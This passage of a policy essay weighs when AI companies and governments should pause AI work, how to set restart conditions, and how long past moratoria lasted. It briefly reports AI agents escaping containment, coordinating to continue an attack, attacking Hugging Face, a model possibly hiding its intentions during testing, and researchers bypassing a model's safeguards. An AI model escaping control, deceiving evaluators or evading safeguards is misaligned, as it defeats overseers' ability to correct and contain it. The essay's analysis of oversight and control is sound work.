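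Before pausing, the company can write down what it expects to see if the alarm is right. For example, it might predict that its newest finished model will complete most week-long research tasks without help. If tests show that the model can't, the alarm was probably premature. The predictions have to be ones the company can check during the pause, using finished models or small trials.

### Smaller stops

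A company has options between carrying on and stopping everything. The table adds two invented ones to the pause that costs 5 and averts 100.

| What the company stops | Cost | Harm averted if the danger is real | Better than doing nothing above | Better than the next smaller stop above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 | 60 | 1.7% | – |
| All work with one model | 5 | 100 | 5% | 10% |
| All automated research | 30 | 150 | 20% | 50% |

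At 27%, stopping all automated research is better than doing nothing, but stopping work with only one model is better than either. The larger stop is worthwhile only if the extra harm it averts outweighs the extra losses it causes. Having a smaller option therefore raises the threshold for the larger one.

Weather forecasters have also narrowed their tornado warnings to a storm's likely path, which disturbs fewer people. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million hours a year, worth $2.7 billion, under county-wide warnings between 1996 and 2004. A company knows less than a forecaster about where the danger is. Because OpenAI's agents could message one another, stopping one run might have left others to continue the same attack.

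Graded stops also suit warnings that state a probability. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, people complied more and made better decisions when the forecast included a probability. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, another experimental study, found that recommendations to act given without a probability were more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect than stated probabilities. Giving both kept most of the benefits of each. So an alert that gives a 27% chance of danger and recommends a pause should lose less credibility after a false alarm than one that only orders staff to stop.

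Explaining a false alarm afterwards also helps. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, writes that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning. Repeated false alarms, she notes, can make warnings less effective over time. A company can easily explain a false alarm caused by a faulty monitor, but it will struggle to explain a pause prompted by concerns about acceleration if it doesn't know whether the alarm was false.

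### When should the work start again?

Easy restarts reduce the losses from a pause, but they also tempt managers to end it too soon. Suppose the company loses 2.5 units a week during a pause and needs four weeks to repair its safeguards. The full pause loses 10 units and averts a harm of 100, so it is worthwhile if the probability of that harm is above 10%. If the company resumes after two weeks without the repair, it has lost 5 units and averted nothing, so the pause isn't worthwhile at any probability. OpenAI's two-day stop in early July came close to this, since its agents found a new way out within a day of the restart.

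The Next Web reports that former OpenAI board member Helen Toner made a similar point about the August pause, arguing that a company should take the time it needs to meet a safety standard instead of waiting for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but expected its length to depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

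A company can resist some of that pressure by setting the restart conditions before it pauses, as Anthropic advises. Each condition needs a test and a result that counts as passing. After a containment failure, for example, the company might require 300 escape attempts in a row to fail. If agents had a 1% chance of escaping on each attempt, the chance of all 300 failing would be about 5%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the agents making them are as capable as those the company wants to contain.

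Conditions for ending a pause over acceleration are harder to write, because the company can't test directly whether faster research will end badly. It can still test whether its safeguards have kept up, for example by requiring its monitors to catch a set share of planted violations by its strongest model. The company may also learn from such a test that it needs a longer pause than it planned.

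Time limits can help or harm, depending on what happens when time runs out and nobody knows the answer. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule the work stops, while under a pause with a fixed end date it resumes. A company could instead set a date by which a named manager must either show that the restart conditions are met or extend the pause and give reasons. This keeps a pause from continuing unnoticed without making the restart automatic.

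Outside reviewers could check that decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns an internal group of company leaders to recommend safeguards. Senior leadership can accept or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Everyone in that chain has some stake in the company's success. In August 2026, Anthropic argued that its safeguards were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, citing a 186-page risk report. OpenAI paused that summer. Each company made its own judgment about its own models, and both may have been right.

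Reviewers may also ask for too much evidence, because they may be blamed if they approve a restart and a disaster follows, while an unnecessary delay harms the company. Agreeing on the test beforehand limits this bias too.

They could also judge afterwards whether the pause was reasonable given what managers knew at the time. People already make this distinction about tornado warnings. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that didn't happen, and 35% described a warning without good cause. If staff learn that an unnecessary pause was reasonable when managers called it, they have less reason to ignore the next alarm.

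## Is government action harder to undo?

Governments can sometimes reverse their own measures quickly, although the case for pausing early inside a company assumes they can't. Some public restrictions last for decades, but in June 2026 the US government suspended access to an AI model and lifted the order 18 days later. Several of the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic imposed on themselves that year lasted longer.

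### Why public measures last

Repealing a law usually takes as many votes as passing it did. In the United States, both houses of Congress and the president normally have to agree, and 41 of the 100 senators can block most bills. A restriction can therefore survive long after most legislators stop supporting it. Federal agencies can change their own rules without Congress, but they generally have to publish a proposal, consider public comments and defend the change in court if someone sues.

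A measure that rests on one official's authority is much easier to end. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in 2023, and his successor revoked it less than 15 months later, on his first day in office. Slow procedures also hold up new rules. In September 2024, the government proposed making AI companies report regularly on their most advanced work, but Fist and colleagues note that it never finalised the rule.

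Once a rule is in force, some people come to depend on it. Auditors and lawyers earn money from it, and companies that have already paid to comply may not want newcomers to escape the expense. A ban can also destroy the businesses that would have campaigned to lift it. AI companies would still have the money and the motive to lobby for a restart after a few months' pause, but after ten years they might have moved abroad or into other work.

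Officials, like outside reviewers of a company's restart, risk more blame for lifting a restriction than for keeping it, because few people notice when a ban delays a cure. A company's managers also face blame for a disaster, but they have to explain lost revenue to investors. Officials feel similar pressure to lift a restriction only when it visibly hurts many people, for example by taking away a product they already use.

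### Could a temporary AI pause become permanent?

Critics of a government pause fear that it would outlast its purpose. Past moratoria on new technology include both short pauses and open-ended bans. In 1974, biologists stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and within a year they agreed on how to resume. The nuclear powers' informal halt to weapons tests began in 1958 and collapsed in 1961. Two years later, a treaty banned tests everywhere except underground, with no end date.

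A pause on AI could become indefinite if legislators wrote it that way, if they kept extending it, or if they replaced it with rules too strict for anyone to satisfy. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany shut its oldest reactors for what was meant to be three months. It never restarted them, and it closed its last reactors in 2023. Building new reactors has always been legal in the United States, but strict regulation is one reason the country's nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990.

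The critics expect an AI pause to be especially likely to be extended, because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe. A model might hide its intentions during testing, so officials who insisted on proof could wait for decades. Chips and training methods would also keep improving during the pause. The longer it lasted, the larger the jump in capability people would expect when it ended, which would give officials another reason to extend it.

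The economist Hanson argues that societies facing big changes have "typically just blocked change indefinitely", with nuclear energy as the classic example. When a reader objected that the United States has 94 working reactors, Hanson answered that nuclear energy's potential was "vastly larger". Another reader pointed out that such evidence comes from places that blocked a technology while others went on using it, so people could see what they were missing. Opponents of a worldwide AI pause would have no successful country to point to, which could make the pause harder to end.

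Supporters of a pause reply that lifting it doesn't have to wait for a general proof of safety. Researchers could keep working, and governments could permit particular kinds of system as experts learned to make them safe. Some supporters don't see an indefinite pause as a failure, because they would be content with permanent restrictions on systems that nobody can show to be safe. The critics' own argument also gives a reason to doubt that a worldwide pause would last. They argue that advanced AI will become so cheap to train that only extremely intrusive policing could stop it everywhere. Without such policing, countries or companies would probably break the pause before it became permanent. A single country's ban could last much longer, because the work could move elsewhere.

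In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an online discussion from 2026, the main critic of pausing, antra, says that politics make ending a pause "virtually impossible" and that rational people can foresee this. If a laboratory expects a six-month pause to last forever, it has little reason to wait and more reason to work in secret from the start. antra also doubts that governments could control the training of new models for more than three or four years before someone defected. The law might then stay in force while those who obeyed it fell behind.

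One participant replies that people would want to end the pause once they had good reason to trust AI systems. Another doubts that anyone could hide a data centre that uses gigawatts of power. antra answers that researchers could find more efficient methods with far less computing power, which is easier to conceal. A pause would also attract talented people who currently assume they can't catch up with the leading laboratories.

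The discussion's author, who at first favoured a pause but became more wary of it, now suggests drafting legislation before a crisis so that governments have a carefully considered law ready. antra expects professional politicians to rewrite any such plan when a crisis comes, and asks why anyone would accept even a 50% chance of bad regulation that does permanent damage. But governments may regulate in a crisis whether or not anyone has prepared. Fist and colleagues warn that public pressure could then produce hasty or draconian measures, and cite a proposed ban on new AI data centres. In that case, a prepared draft would be worth having if it were better than what legislators would write in a hurry.

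### How long did other measures last?

The table compares seven public measures with one pause that scientists imposed on themselves. These cases were chosen to cover a range of outcomes, so they can't show how often public measures persist.

| Measure | Who acted | Planned length | Actual length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Claude Fable 5, 2026 | US Commerce Department | No end date announced | 18 days | A letter from the commerce secretary, after new safeguards and promises |
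| Restriction of ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Italy's data protection authority | Until OpenAI addressed its concerns | About four weeks | OpenAI's changes to privacy notices and user controls |
| EU duties for high-risk AI systems | EU legislators | Permanent, starting in August 2026 | Start postponed to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others | Not ended; an amending law changed the dates |
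| Deepwater drilling moratorium, 2010 | US Interior Department | Six months | About four and a half months | New safety rules |
| Funding pause on gain-of-function research, 2014 | US government | Until a review was complete | Three years and two months | A new system for reviewing proposals |
| Ban on civil supersonic flight over US land, 1973 | US Federal Aviation Administration | No end date | 52 years before a president ordered its repeal | An executive order in June 2025 started the repeal |
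| Commercial whaling moratorium, agreed in 1982 | International Whaling Commission | No end date, with a review by 1990 | Still in force | Not ended |
| Pause in H5N1 influenza research, 2012 | The researchers themselves | 60 days | About a year | New safety guidance and government reviews |

Each of the shortest measures had an identifiable official who could end it and a company or industry that wanted it ended. The Commerce Department could release Fable 5 with a letter, and Italy's regulator gave OpenAI a list of changes to make. Oil companies could also go to court. A judge blocked the first version of the drilling moratorium within a month, and the Interior Department had to issue another.

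Work doesn't always resume as soon as a government lifts a restriction. The Interior Department ended its deepwater drilling moratorium in October 2010 but didn't approve the first new well of the kind it had stopped until the end of February 2011. For companies that needed a permit, the stop lasted about nine months, twice as long as the moratorium.

The gain-of-function pause stopped federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It was to end after a review of the risks and a new policy, but officials controlled the review's timetable and scientists could do little to hurry it. A pause on AI research that ended "when experts have assessed the danger" could last a long time for the same reason.

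The supersonic ban was meant to protect people from sonic booms, but it prohibited speed rather than noise. Even a quieter aircraft couldn't fly faster than sound over land without special permission. The ban also made supersonic airliners less attractive to build, so few companies had a reason to campaign against it. Similarly, an AI rule that limits training compute could keep restricting large models even if researchers later found a safe way to train them.

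The moratorium on commercial whaling has been very hard to revoke because the International Whaling Commission needs a three-quarters majority to set new catch limits. Just over a quarter of the votes can therefore keep the moratorium in place. But it does not bind every country, since the rules let members opt out by objecting. Norway objected and still hunts whales commercially, while Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

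Private pauses can also last longer than planned. In January 2012, after two laboratories had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets, 39 scientists promised to stop such work for 60 days so that governments and others could discuss it. The pause lasted about a year because the scientists were waiting for decisions they didn't control. When they ended it, those who depended on US funding still had to wait for new American rules. A company is in a better position if its own managers can decide when to restart, but it could face similar delays if it made the restart depend on a regulator or an agreement among rivals.

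The EU's high-risk duties differ from the other cases because legislators postponed them before they took effect. The duties cover AI used for tasks such as hiring or deciding who gets credit. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, less than a week before the first duties were due to start. The change took eight months even with a deadline and broad support from industry.

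### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The suspension of Fable 5 is the closest public counterpart to the company pauses of 2026, although it restricted the use of a finished model and didn't stop research. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected security organisations. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

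Anthropic's statement attributes the order only to "the US government". National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued it, and calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) names the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export control agency.

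The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls* describes a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes this, saying the technique led the model to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If Anthropic is right, the suspension was a false alarm, but Anthropic had a strong interest in saying so.

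On June 26, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Lutnick explained that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

The department revoked its order completely, but Anthropic did not return to the position it had held on June 11. It had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious ways to bypass those safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic gave no end date for these promises.

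Officials can also restrict a model without issuing an order. DW reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. An informal request doesn't have to be repealed, but it leaves a company with little to challenge in court and no agreed end point for the restriction.

Anthropic thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Such a process would take longer to create than an export order and be harder to change. Companies would have a clearer idea of what could trigger a suspension and how they could end it.

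### Giving a law an end date

Legislators can make a measure easier to end by adding a *sunset clause*, which makes it expire on a set date unless they vote to renew it. Its supporters then have to win a vote to keep it. In 1994, Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. But a measure with a sunset clause can still become permanent. Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

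A sunset clause lowers the losses from a false alarm but makes the measure less reliable when the danger is real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restriction causes losses of 10 a year. Without an end date, it lasts ten years on average, for a total loss of 100. If the danger is real, it averts a harm of 400, so it is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 25%. With a two-year limit, the loss is only 20. But legislators might let the restriction lapse too soon, so it averts only 200 on average, after subtracting the losses from any renewal. The two-year version is worthwhile above 10%, and the open-ended one is better above 40%. Governments can therefore act on weaker evidence if a measure expires soon, as long as the sunset date leaves enough time to learn something before the vote on renewal.

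A measure that is easy to revoke also constrains companies less. If rivals expect a restriction to end in six months, they may stockpile chips, prepare training data and lobby against renewal instead of changing their plans. Voluntary promises are weaker still, as Anthropic showed when it rewrote its promise to pause.

A law that binds every rival may be worth having because it is hard to revoke. In the earlier example with three rivals, each had a 25% chance of causing the disaster after the company stopped, and pausing was barely better than going on. Suppose an easily revoked law cut each rival's chance to 15%, while a durable one cut it to 5%. Pausing would then be better than going on by about 11 under the first law and 24.6 under the second. The durable law would be worth choosing as long as being harder to end added less than about 13.6 in losses.

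That advantage depends on the law covering the rivals that matter. Fist, Khan and colleagues worry in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that rules that bind only American companies could put them at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. An international agreement could avoid this, but each side would need to check how the other was using its AI chips without seeing its secrets. The technology for this is immature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide are working on it. Until it is ready, a durable American law might hold back the most closely supervised companies while leaving their foreign rivals free.

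Legislators could also tie a measure's end to a condition, so that it expires without a vote once the danger has passed. A ban on supersonic flight written as a noise limit would have allowed any aircraft quiet enough to meet it. For AI, legislators could use the same test, based on planted violations, that a company might set for its own restart. If nobody could devise a convincing test, the measure would stay in force indefinitely, as critics of a pause fear.

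### What a company can't take back

A company can't retract its public explanation for a pause, even after it restarts training. Regulators, legislators and people suing the company can use that explanation, and their inquiries may continue long after the work resumes. Italy's regulator let ChatGPT return in April 2023 but kept investigating, and in December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, which OpenAI said it would appeal. The company also can't control how quickly outsiders respond once they have information about a danger. The order against Fable 5, for example, came three days after the model's release.

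This adds to the cost of an internal pause. Suppose a government measure would cost the company 100, and explaining a pause makes that measure five percentage points more likely. Explaining the pause then adds an expected cost of 5, as much as the pause itself cost in the earlier example. Managers might respond by pausing quietly, or by continuing the research so that they have nothing to explain. The public may see the explanation as a benefit, because it could lead to an inquiry that uncovers dangers the company missed.

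Mandatory reporting would reduce the advantage of staying silent. Fist and colleagues say that neither California's SB-53 nor New York's RAISE Act, the two main state laws on advanced AI, would have required OpenAI to disclose its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving internal use. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would cover internal models that show without prompting that they can materially speed up or automate AI research. It would require companies to report this capability, one of the main signs of self-accelerating progress, whether or not they paused, so pausing would no longer be what revealed the danger.

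A government may also impose its own pause after a private one ends. The influenza researchers ended theirs in January 2013. Twenty-one months later, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding much of the same kind of work for more than three years.
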